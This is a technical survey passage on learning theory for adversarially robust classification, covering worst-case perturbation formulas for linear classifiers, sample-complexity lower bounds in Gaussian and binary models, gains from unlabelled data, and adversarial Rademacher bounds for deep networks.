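The bad class of VC dimension 1 depends on isolated points, which suggests relaxing the definition of an error. Under probabilistic robustness, the classifier fails on an input only if it is wrong on more than a share ρ of the perturbations, say 1%, under a fixed distribution such as the uniform distribution on a ball. This guarantee is weaker because an attacker who searches may find the perturbations on which the classifier is wrong.

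Montasser and colleagues constructed a problem that no proper learner can solve with any number of examples, but the relaxation makes it no harder than ordinary learning. Suppose the perturbation sets are balls with the uniform distribution. Each classifier answers −1 only at isolated points, which have probability zero, so for any ρ, even ρ = 0, every classifier in the class has the same loss on every example and any of them is optimal.

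A small change to the construction shows that the relaxation doesn't always help. All the classifiers now answer −1 on one common region that fills exactly a share ρ of each ball, and disjoint tiny regions outside it replace the exceptional points. The VC dimension is still 1, because every classifier gives the common region the same label. But $h_b$ is now wrong on slightly more than ρ of the ball around $x_i$ when $b_i=1$, and on exactly ρ when $b_i=0$. The relaxed losses again form every pattern, so the argument against proper learners still applies.

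This counterexample depends on a sharp cut-off at ρ. A proper learner can avoid it if we allow its classifier to be wrong on a share of up to 2ρ of the perturbations but compare it with the best classifier at ρ. The learner draws $k=16\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\rho$ random perturbations of each training input and counts an error if the classifier is wrong on a share of more than 1.5ρ of them. By a Chernoff bound, for any given classifier and input, this test accepts a share above 2ρ or rejects one below ρ with probability at most ε. The earlier count for $k$ corruptions applies to these losses too, so their VC dimension is of order $d\log k$, and the sample complexity is that of ordinary learning up to a logarithmic factor. For ρ = 1% and ε = 5%, the learner draws about 4,800 perturbations per input, and for $d=100$ the VC dimension of the losses is below 1,800.

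## Linear classifiers, where the worst attack has a formula

The VC dimension of halfspaces stays the same under attack, but it is one more than the number of input features, or 3,073 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph. Bounds based on the size of the weights can be tighter, and they show why some attacks require more data than others. In this section, ε is the attacker's radius, $d$ is the number of input features, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$.

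### Deriving the worst attack

The proof for halfspaces relied on a formula for the worst attack on the margin $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is right. If the attacker adds δ to the input, the margin changes by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. By Hölder's inequality, this change can't go below $-\|\delta\|\,\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is again the dual norm, and some δ always reaches that limit. Therefore

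$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

An attacker who may change every feature by up to ε (an $\ell_\infty$ attack) shifts each one by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the limit is on Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$), the attacker moves the input straight toward the decision boundary and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the attacker changes only the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$. For $w=(3,-4)$, the three attacks lower the margin by 7ε, 5ε and 4ε.

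Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, used this formula to turn the robust risk into an ordinary risk. If the loss never increases with the margin, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at the reduced margin. When the limit is on each feature, the one-step gradient search from the opening section finds exactly the worst attack, so there is no attack gap. If the loss is also convex, the training problem is convex, and an optimizer can bring the optimization error as close to zero as we like, leaving only the statistical terms.

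The formula also relates adversarial training to an ordinary penalty on large weights. For the hinge loss, which is the larger of 0 and 1 minus the margin, an attack adds at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to the loss of an example. It adds nothing if the margin is still at least 1 after the attack. Khim and Loh point out that a known method for guarding against every data distribution in a ball adds this penalty for every example, which is too cautious when a good robust classifier exists.

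### What the attack adds to the complexity

Suppose the learner may use any weights with $\|w\|_p\le W$. For a loss whose slope is at most 1, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most the complexity of the attacked margins, which is

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\big[w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_*\big],\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i,\quad v=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i.$$

For a given $w$, the attack lowers the margin by the same amount on every example, so the attack term depends on the random signs only through their average $v$. The signs largely cancel, so $v$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. The attack term can raise the supremum only when $v$ is negative, and negative values contribute half of the mean of $|v|$. The term therefore adds at most $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$ times the largest dual norm in the class, on average over the signs.

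Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved a bound of this kind for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, covered every $\ell_r$ attack and halved the constant. Writing $\mathcal R$ for the complexity without an attacker and $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ for that of the attacked margins, their result is

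$$\tilde{\mathcal R}\le\mathcal R+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\max\big(1,\,d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\big).$$

They also proved that $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ is at least as large as $\mathcal R$ and at least $1/\sqrt2$ times the added term. The proof replaces $w$ with $-w$, which leaves the complexity unchanged but reverses the sign of $w\cdot u$. Averaging the two versions cancels the $w\cdot u$ part and leaves the attack term as a lower bound. Reversing all the random signs as well cancels the attack term instead and leaves $\mathcal R$ as a lower bound.

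### When the input dimension enters

The power of $d$ appears because a weight vector can be short in the learner's norm but long in the dual of the attacker's norm. For example, a vector of Euclidean length 1 with its weight spread evenly over $d$ features has entries of size $1/\sqrt d$, whose absolute values add up to $\sqrt d$. The factor disappears when $1/r+1/p\ge1$.

| Attacker's limit | Learner's limit | Dimension factor | $d=3{,}072$ |
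|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | 1 | 1 |
| Each feature ($\ell_\infty$) | Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | $\sqrt d$ | 55 |
| Each feature ($\ell_\infty$) | Largest weight ($\ell_\infty$) | $d$ | 3,072 |
| Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) | Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) | Largest weight ($\ell_\infty$) | $\sqrt d$ | 55 |

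The units of ε differ between rows with different attackers. A Euclidean ball must have radius $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ to contain every change of up to ε per feature, so the fourth row does not avoid the limitation in the second.

Khim and Loh's bound on the robust risk, for weights of Euclidean length at most 1, includes the extra term $\varepsilon\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 pixel values, and the usual attack may change each by up to 8/255 of its range, so $\varepsilon\sqrt d\approx1.74$. The extra term falls to 0.01 with about 30,000 examples and to 0.008 with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

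The term that is present even without an attacker, $2X/\sqrt n$, is a bigger obstacle in this bound than the attack. Here $X$ is the largest Euclidean length of an input. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $X$ can be as large as $\sqrt d$, which makes this term up to 64 times the attack's term. For images, the dimension can therefore enter the ordinary bound through $X$, although that bound is usually described as dimension-free.

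If the learner instead keeps the sum of absolute weights below 1, the attack's term is only $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, which falls below 0.01 with ten examples. But this class is much smaller. It excludes the evenly spread classifier of Euclidean length 1, whose absolute weights sum to 55, and raising the limit $W$ to 55 to admit it restores the term to $1.74/\sqrt n$. The constraint saves data only if some classifier does well with most of its weight on few features. The guarantee also still depends weakly on the dimension, since the ordinary bound of Awasthi and colleagues for this class contains the factor $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$, or 4.2 here.

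Yin and colleagues checked both effects on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by training linear classifiers on 1,000 images at a time. A stronger $\ell_1$ penalty reduced the robust generalization gap, though this need not lower the robust risk, because a heavy penalty can raise the training loss. They also stored the same images with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels while keeping each image's Euclidean length fixed, and the gap grew with the number of pixels. Keeping the length fixed makes each pixel fainter as the number of pixels grows, so the same ε also becomes a stronger attack relative to the image, which is the effect the formula describes.

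With more than two classes, the attack still has a formula. The attack lowers the correct class's lead over another class by ε times the $\ell_1$ distance between their weight vectors. But the bound for $K$ classes multiplies the attack's term by $2K\sqrt K$, or 63 for ten classes, which raises the 30,000 examples to about 121 million. Yin and colleagues proved no matching lower bound for this case, so much of the increase may come from the proof method.

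*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) accounts for the attack in the training loss, so its bound needs only the ordinary complexity term. If no attack can change the score by more than ζ, this loss is zero only on examples with a margin of at least 2ζ. The bound still depends on the dimension through ζ, which is 1.74 for the photographs with unit Euclidean weights, so an example needs a margin of about 3.5 to have zero loss. For Euclidean norms, the complexity of linear scores is at most $1/\sqrt n$ times the limits on the inputs and weights. The paper states this for any pair of dual norms, but it is not true in general. If the inputs are $n$ different coordinate unit vectors and each weight may be +1 or −1, the class fits every pattern of signs and its complexity is at least 1.

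### Two Gaussian classes

The lower bound on $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ limits guarantees that hold for every classifier in the class at once, but a learner can sometimes succeed without one, as the voting method showed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved a limit that applies to every learning algorithm.

In this model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each feature. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$, so a typical feature has a signal of about 1, while $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, a single feature reveals almost nothing about the label, but all the features together separate the classes almost perfectly.

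The learner uses the average of the vectors $y_ix_i$ as its weights, which equal θ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ on each feature. A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because the errors in the individual weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the features. They don't cancel under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because the attacker lowers the margin by ε times the absolute value of every weight, including weights that are mostly noise. The noise contributes about $0.8\,\sigma d/\sqrt n$ to $\|w\|_1$, while the average margin is about $d$. The noise stops mattering only when $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ is below a constant, so $n$ must be of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

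To see the size of the effect, take a million features, σ = 20, ε = 1/4 and a θ whose entries are all 1. Applying the formula to a typical weight vector gives:

| Examples | Ordinary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 98% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 17% |
| 30 | practically 0 | below 0.1% |

After training on one example, the classifier correctly classifies more than 99% of unaltered inputs, but the attacker can still fool it on almost all of them. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues' theorem guarantees a robust risk of at most 1% with on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ training examples. If $\varepsilon$ is below $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$, one example is also enough for robustness.

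### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random from a standard normal distribution, since a learner that knew θ would need no data. Given $n$ examples, θ is still normally distributed, with mean $\bar z$. Given the same examples, a new positive input is therefore normally distributed around $\bar z$ and a new negative one around $-\bar z$, with the same spread.

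If every entry of $\bar z$ is at most ε in size, the attacker can shift all positive inputs by $-\bar z$ and all negative inputs by $+\bar z$. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at 0, and any classifier errs half the time on average. The entries of $\bar z$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times that. It stays below ε as long as $n$ is at most of order

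$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{\log d}=\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

leaving out constants. Up to that point, the expected robust risk is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, hardly better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

This attacker computes one shift per class from the training sample, commits to it without seeing the classifier, and still wins. The learner can't prevent this by randomising or by using a different architecture. The same shifts work against all algorithms trained on that sample, so attacks also transfer between classifiers in this model.

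The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. With a million features, σ = 20 and ε = 1/4, the explicit version of the bound guarantees that the expected robust risk is at least about 29% after one example, but after two examples the guaranteed minimum is almost zero. Averaging needs between 20 and 30 examples. The theorem leaves open whether a cleverer algorithm could use far fewer.

This is consistent with the unchanged VC dimension of halfspaces, because VC bounds describe the hardest distributions, on which ordinary learning already takes about $d$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is unusually easy, and even robust learning there takes far fewer than $d$ examples.

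### Binary features and thresholding

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Feature $i$ equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where θ is now an unknown vector of signs and τ is a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy.

Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack, of order $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ for a fixed level of robust risk. The formula also shows that they withstand only small attacks. Even with the ideal weights $w=\theta$, the average margin is $2\tau d$ and the attacker removes $\varepsilon d$, so an attack with ε above 2τ makes the classifier misclassify most inputs. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear classifier has a small robust risk once ε exceeds 3τ. At the largest ε that linear classifiers can handle, which is of order $d^{-1/4}$, they need on the order of $\sqrt d$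 examples, up to logarithms, as in the Gaussian model.

Now suppose the classifier first replaces each feature with +1 if it is at least 0 and with −1 otherwise. The original features are all +1 or −1, so an attacker who can change each one by less than 1 can't flip its sign, and this step recovers the original input exactly. The robust risk then equals the ordinary error, and one example is enough for any ε below 1.

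The thresholding step doesn't change unaltered inputs, so the two kinds of classifier give identical answers on all the data a learner could collect. They differ only on points the attacker creates. A developer therefore can't use ordinary accuracy to choose between the two classes, and needs to know how the data and the perturbation sets relate. In the Gaussian model, no choice of class would help, because the lower bound applies to every class.

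Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 experiments fit this account. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and networks with a fixed thresholding layer at the input needed far fewer training images to become robust there. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

### Sharper rates for Gaussian classes

In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) measure the difficulty of a Gaussian problem by $r$, the distance left between the two class means after the attacker pulls them as close together as its limit allows. This distance is measured in units of the noise. The lowest robust risk is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $r/2$. For the two normal classes in the section on equilibria, $r$ is 1, which gives the same 30.9% as before.

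The ordinary distance between the means can be a poor guide to $r$. Suppose the class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the noise has standard deviation 1, and $\mu$ has length 6, so the ordinary error is about one in a billion. Suppose also that an attacker can change each feature by up to $6/\sqrt d$, which is 0.11 for $d=3{,}072$. If all the signal is in one feature, the attacker raises the error only to about two in a billion. If the signal is spread evenly over all the features, the attacker can erase it, and the robust risk is 1/2.

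The best robust classifier is linear. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack and independent noise of equal size on each feature, its weights come from $\mu$ by shrinking every entry towards zero by ε and dropping the entries smaller than that. Plain averaging estimates $\mu$ itself, so even with unlimited data it can miss the best classifier. Dan and colleagues estimate the means and covariance from the sample and then compute the best classifier for those estimates. The excess robust risk is at most of order

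$$r\,e^{-r^2/8}\cdot\frac dn,$$

and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than lower-order factors in $r$. The rate is $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in the Rademacher bounds, and the attacker affects it only through $r$. If an attack reduces $r$ from 4 to 2, the bound calls for 2.2 times as many examples to reach the same excess risk. The lowest achievable risk rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, which is the larger loss.

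The method has to invert an estimated covariance matrix, which takes more than $d$ examples. The result therefore does not cover sample sizes of about $\sqrt d$, and it does not replace Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap between ordinary and robust sample sizes to a more general family of Gaussian models.

### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

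The extra examples in the Gaussian model only reduce the noise in the weights, which requires few labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that self-training can reduce this noise. The learner fits a first classifier to a few labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for many unlabelled inputs, and averages the inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, to get the final weights.

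Wrong guesses do little harm. If two thirds of the guesses are right, they outnumber the wrong ones by a third of the total, so the average still points along θ but with about a third of the strength. Shrinking a weight vector doesn't change any prediction, with or without an attack, and the noise averages out as the number of inputs grows. The full proof also has to account for how the guesses depend on the noise in the inputs.

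Carmon and colleagues scale the noise so that $n_0$ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most 1/3. The learner can then reach a robust risk of 0.1% with either $4n_0\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ labelled examples, or $n_0$ labelled and $288n_0\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled ones. For a million features, $n_0=100$ and ε = 1/4, that means 2,500 labelled examples, or 100 labelled and 180,000 unlabelled. Both results assume that $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$, which is 6.25 here, exceeds an unspecified constant.

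Two other papers, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), independently reached the same conclusion for this model. More unlabelled inputs are needed if some come from an irrelevant source. If half of them are pure noise, Carmon and colleagues' bound requires twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

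The same team tested the idea on neural networks. They used an ordinary network to guess labels for unlabelled images, then trained a second network to resist attack. In their 2019 results on CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 of these images gave 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the method they built on, which used only labelled images. Self-training on the same images without an attacker left accuracy under attack at 0%. Because the attacks were gradient searches, the true robust accuracy may be lower. The extra images were also unusually well matched to the task, because the team had used an image classifier to pick them from a larger collection that contains CIFAR-10.

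A test on photographs of house numbers better isolates the role of labels. Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 training images with their labels removed, which raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training on the 73,000 labelled images alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

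## Deep networks with bounded weights

For linear classifiers, a formula for the worst attack turns the robust risk into an ordinary risk, but deep networks have no such formula. The standard proofs for deep networks, which analyze one layer at a time, also fail when an attacker chooses the inputs. In 2022, two teams overcame this problem and proved bounds that hold for the true worst-case loss. These bounds require far more examples than any real dataset contains, and later work has mostly removed individual factors from them.

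The class consists of networks with $L$ layers,

$$f(x)=W_L\,\rho\big(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x)\cdots)\big).$$

The matrix $W_j$ contains the weights of layer $j$, and the activation function ρ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The learner may use any weights with $\|W_j\|\le M_j$, where the norm is usually the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. We assume from here on that the activation and the loss both have slope at most 1. Moving the input a Euclidean distance $t$ then changes the loss by at most $t\,M_1M_2\cdots M_L$, and some version of this product of norms appears in nearly every bound below.

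### Why layer-by-layer proofs fail

Without an attacker, the Rademacher complexity of the $L$-layer networks is at most $2M_L$ times that of the networks with $L-1$ layers. Applying this bound repeatedly removes one layer at a time until only a linear class remains, whose complexity is easy to bound. The resulting bound is of order $X\,2^L\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$, where $X$ is the largest Euclidean length of an input. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir reduced the factor $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$ in 2018, which for ten layers is about 3 instead of 1,024.

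Every step of this argument compares two classes on the same $n$ inputs. Under attack, the inputs can differ between networks, because the attacker's choice depends on all the layers. Suppose an input at 0 on a line has the label +1, the attacker has radius 1, and the first layer has two ReLU units, which receive $x$ and $-x$. If the last layer subtracts the second unit from the first, the score equals $x$, so the attacker moves the input to −1, where the units output 0 and 1. If the last layer subtracts the first unit from the second, the score equals $-x$, so the attacker moves the input to +1, where the units output 1 and 0. The last layers of the two networks therefore receive different numbers, even though the first layers are the same.

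Xiao and colleagues trace the failure to the peeling step, which leaves the shorter network evaluated on the worst-case inputs for the full network. The adversarial Rademacher complexity of the class of shorter networks instead uses the worst-case inputs for each shorter network, so the recursion can't continue. Proofs based on covering numbers have the same problem. They cover one layer's outputs while holding the previous layer's outputs fixed, but under attack the previous layer's outputs depend on later layers.

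### Early ways round the maximum

In the same work that treats linear classifiers, Khim and Loh moved the maximization inside the network, so that each unit receives its own worst-case input. The resulting surrogate loss is never below the true worst-case loss, and ordinary peeling works on it. However, a real attacker must choose one input for all units. Suppose two units both output $x$, the last layer subtracts the second from the first, and the attacker can move the input $x=1$ by up to 1/2. The score is 0 whatever the attacker does, but the surrogate gives the first unit the input 1/2 and the second 3/2, for a score of −1. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, point out that the gap between the surrogate and the true worst-case loss can grow exponentially with depth.

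Khim and Loh's guarantee bounds the robust risk by the surrogate's training loss plus a complexity term. This is useful to a learner who trains on the surrogate, but it doesn't bound the robust generalization gap. A surrogate can have a small generalization gap just because it is loose. For example, a surrogate that equals 1 for every network and input has a gap of 0. Yin and colleagues' surrogate, which comes from semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimization over matrices), has the same limitation and covers only networks with one hidden layer.

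In 2021, Gao and Wang replaced the worst-case loss with the loss under the one-step gradient attack. This loss never exceeds the worst-case loss, so their bound leaves out the attack gap. They also had to assume that the gradient of the loss has at least some fixed length κ > 0 everywhere, because near a zero gradient a tiny change in the weights can reverse the direction of the attack. Their bound goes to infinity as κ falls to 0.

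Awasthi and colleagues kept the true worst-case loss and analysed the best attack on a network with one hidden layer. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging the Gap* that the general form of the resulting bound contains the factor $1+\sqrt{d(m+1)}$ for $d$ input features and $m$ hidden units. For a photograph with 3,072 pixel values and a network with 100 hidden units, the factor is 558. A second version has no explicit width factor but requires ReLU units and further conditions on the weights. Analysing the best attack becomes intractable with more hidden layers.

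Another approach treats the attack as a transport map to a new data distribution, as in the equilibrium theorems, but limits only the average distance to ε. The robust risk is then at most the highest risk of any distribution within that average distance of the original. For the losses considered here, that is at most the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon\prod_jM_j$. If the product is 8 and the radius is 0.1, the added term is 0.8, however much data the learner collects. This approach bounds the robust risk, but not the gap between the worst-case loss on the sample and the worst-case loss on new data.

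### Replacing the attacker with a larger sample

Mustafa and colleagues bound the true worst-case loss by replacing the attacker's choices with a finite cover. Let Λ be the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the perturbation, and let η be the cover's required accuracy. The construction has three steps.

1. List finitely many perturbations so that every allowed perturbation is within $\eta/(2\Lambda)$ of one on the list.
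2. Form an enlarged sample that contains every training example with every perturbation on the list.
3. Take an ordinary cover of the networks' losses on the enlarged sample, accurate to $\eta/2$ at every point.

For any network, the cover contains a function that is within $\eta/2$ of the network's loss at every listed perturbation. Moving from any other perturbation to the nearest listed one changes the loss by at most another $\eta/2$. The largest value of the covering function over the list is therefore within $\eta$ of the worst-case loss. The third step does not involve a maximum, so it can use any known covering bound for ordinary losses, whether for linear classifiers or deep networks.

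With 100 input features, Λ = 8, a radius of 0.1 and η = 0.1, the standard estimate allows up to $48^{100}$ perturbations per example in the enlarged sample, or about $10^{168}$. The covering bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of points, and the generalization bound depends on the square root of that logarithm, so the bound grows far less than the sample does. For 50,000 examples, the square root rises from 3.3 to about 20. In general, the logarithm of the number of points is proportional to $d$, so accounting for the attacker multiplies the generalization bound by about $\sqrt d$.

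For deep networks under a Euclidean attack, the resulting bound on the robust generalization gap is, up to logarithms, of order

$$\frac{L\,(X+\varepsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_js_j\,\Big(\sum_j\frac{a_j^2}{s_j^2}\Big)^{1/2}\sqrt d.$$

Here $s_j$ is the spectral norm of $W_j$, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, and $a_j$ is a larger norm of the same matrix. The training loss is zero only on examples that keep a margin of at least γ under attack. In the 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues, the last factor is at least $\sqrt{Ld}$, because the length of the list also depends on the product of the norms.

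The method's main strength is that the factor $\sqrt d$ depends on how many numbers the attacker chooses rather than on the size of the input. An attacker who rotates or shears an image by choosing the four entries of a 2-by-2 matrix gives a factor of $\sqrt4=2$, while one who can alter 3,072 pixel values separately gives a factor of 55. Such a rotation can change individual pixels by their full range, so a bound for small changes to each pixel wouldn't cover it. The bound also depends on the number of classes only through a logarithm, whereas Yin and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers has a factor of 63 for ten classes. For linear classifiers under the usual attacks, however, the list is unnecessary, and the direct formula gives a bound without the extra $\sqrt d$.

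Mustafa and colleagues also prove a faster rate for smooth losses. If the network's robust training loss is 0, the bound shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Apart from constants and logarithms, the new bound is the square of the old one, so it is smaller only when the old bound is below 1.

### Comparing two networks at one input

Xiao and colleagues leave the perturbation set as it is and cover the weights. They therefore have to show that two networks with similar weights have similar worst-case losses, even though the attacker may choose a different input for each.

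Fix a training example and write $h_1(x')$ and $h_2(x')$ for the losses of two networks when the attacker substitutes $x'$. Let $\tilde h_1$ and $\tilde h_2$ be the largest values of these losses over the perturbation set. The key lemma says that some single input $\bar x$ in the perturbation set satisfies

$$|\tilde h_1-\tilde h_2|\le|h_1(\bar x)-h_2(\bar x)|.$$

For the proof, let $x_1$ be the worst input for the first network and $x_2$ the worst for the second. Both exist if the perturbation set is compact and the losses are continuous. Suppose $\tilde h_1$ is at least as large as $\tilde h_2$. Because $x_2$ is the worst input for the second network, $h_2(x_2)\ge h_2(x_1)$, and therefore

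$$0\le h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_2)\le h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_1).$$

So $\bar x=x_1$ works. If $\tilde h_2$ is larger, the same argument works with $\bar x=x_2$. Xiao and colleagues call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example.

For example, suppose the attacker has two inputs to choose from. The first network's losses on them are 0.9 and 0.2, and the second network's are 0.3 and 0.6. The worst-case losses are 0.9 and 0.6, which differ by 0.3. The first network has the higher worst-case loss, and it occurs at the first input. The two networks' ordinary losses at that input differ by 0.6, which is more than the difference between their worst-case losses.

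The two networks now face the same input, so the proof can swap their layers one at a time. Suppose we replace each $W_j$ with the nearest matrix on a grid, at a distance of at most $\delta_j$. The vector that enters layer $j$ has length at most $(X+\varepsilon)\prod_{k<j}M_k$. Replacing the layer's weights changes its output by at most $\delta_j$ times that length, and the later layers magnify the change by at most $\prod_{k>j}M_k$. Adding up the changes gives

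$$|f(\bar x)-f_{\text{grid}}(\bar x)|\le(X+\varepsilon)\sum_j\delta_j\prod_{k\ne j}M_k.$$

This holds for every point in the perturbation set, so it doesn't matter that $\bar x$ depends on all the layers of both networks. Covering the outputs of each layer would have required knowing the inputs in advance, but a grid of weights doesn't. The drawback is that the grid has to cover every weight. If layer $j$ has $h_j$ units and receives $h_{j-1}$ numbers, its grid has up to $(3M_j/\delta_j)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$ matrices. Dudley's integral, which combines covers of every accuracy into one bound on the Rademacher complexity, then gives the theorem. For a single output and a Euclidean attack, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most

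$$\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\,(X+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{\ln(3L)\sum_{j=1}^Lh_jh_{j-1}}\ \prod_{j=1}^LM_j.$$

With several classes, the constant 24 becomes $48/\gamma$, and the number of classes affects the bound only through the size and norm of the last layer. If the attacker may change every feature by up to ε, $X$ becomes the largest absolute value of a feature, and the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt d$. As with linear classifiers, this factor disappears if the learner instead limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, which gives a smaller class of networks.

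Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. When the activation is the identity, there is a dataset for which the complexity of the attacked scores is at least a constant times $(X+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. In the proof, one unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x$, and each later layer multiplies this number by $M_j$. The network is then a linear classifier whose weight vector can be as long as the product of all the norms, so the lower bound for linear classifiers applies. Any upper bound that holds for every activation and dataset must therefore include the product of the norms, but the factors for depth and width might be avoidable.

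Both teams claim the first bound on the true adversarial loss of deep networks. Mustafa and colleagues made the claim at a conference in July 2022. Xiao and colleagues make it in their 2026 journal article, and in a 2024 paper they date their result to 2022 and say that Mustafa and colleagues' bound came later. Mustafa and colleagues cite a 2021 manuscript by Xiao's team with the same title as the journal article, so some version of that work predates the conference. The proofs differ, and each gives a bound with a factor that the other avoids.

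### A network with three layers

A small network shows how large the Frobenius-norm bound is. It has 100 input features, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, which makes 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100 weights. Each layer has a norm of at most 2, each input has a length of at most 1, and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of 0.1. A norm of 2 is a strict limit for a layer of this size. The 100-by-100 identity matrix, which only copies its input, has a norm of 10. The theorem gives

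$$\frac{24\cdot1.1\cdot\sqrt{20{,}100\,\ln9}\cdot8}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{44{,}400}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, this is about 198. The complexity of losses between 0 and 1 is never above 1/2, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. It falls below 1/2 only at about 8 billion examples and reaches 0.1 near $2\times10^{11}$. The bound on the robust generalization gap contains twice the complexity, so it needs four times as many examples to reach the same level. Trained image networks have norm products far above 8, so their bounds are even larger.

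Removing the attacker by setting ε to 0 lowers the bound by only 9%. The number of weights has a much larger effect, contributing a factor of $\sqrt{20{,}100}$, or 142. Golowich and colleagues' peeling bound for the same network without an attacker has no such factor. Without its constant, that bound is $8\sqrt3/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 for 50,000 examples.

The proof also loses a lot by letting the losses range as widely as the norms allow, although the generalization bound already assumes that they lie between 0 and 1. A more direct use of the same grid avoids this loss. With an accuracy of 0.01, the logarithm of the number of grid networks is at most $20{,}100\ln7{,}920$, or about 180,000. The usual bound for a finite class then limits the complexity to

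$$0.01+\sqrt{\frac{180{,}000}{2n}}=0.01+\frac{300}{\sqrt n}.$$

This simpler bound reaches 0.1 at about 11 million examples, so the figure of $2\times10^{11}$ comes from the proof technique and doesn't show that robust learning needs that much data. The simpler bound still gives 1.35 for 50,000 examples, and it gets worse as networks grow because it essentially counts weights. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to raw scores. Losses that can't exceed 1 may have a much lower complexity.

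### Spectral norms and tolerance to noise

A PAC-Bayesian bound measures how much random noise the trained weights can tolerate. If adding noise barely changes the outputs, the network can't have memorised much of the sample through the exact values of its weights. This argument is harder to apply under attack because the noisy network has different adversarial examples from the original one.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse extended this kind of bound in 2018 to several specific attacks, but they also had to assume that the gradient has at least length κ. For a one-step attack, their bound contains the extra term

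$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\Big(\prod_js_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i\prod_{j\le i}s_j\Big).$$

With three layers of spectral norm 2, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, this term is 1,120, and it grows without bound as κ approaches 0.

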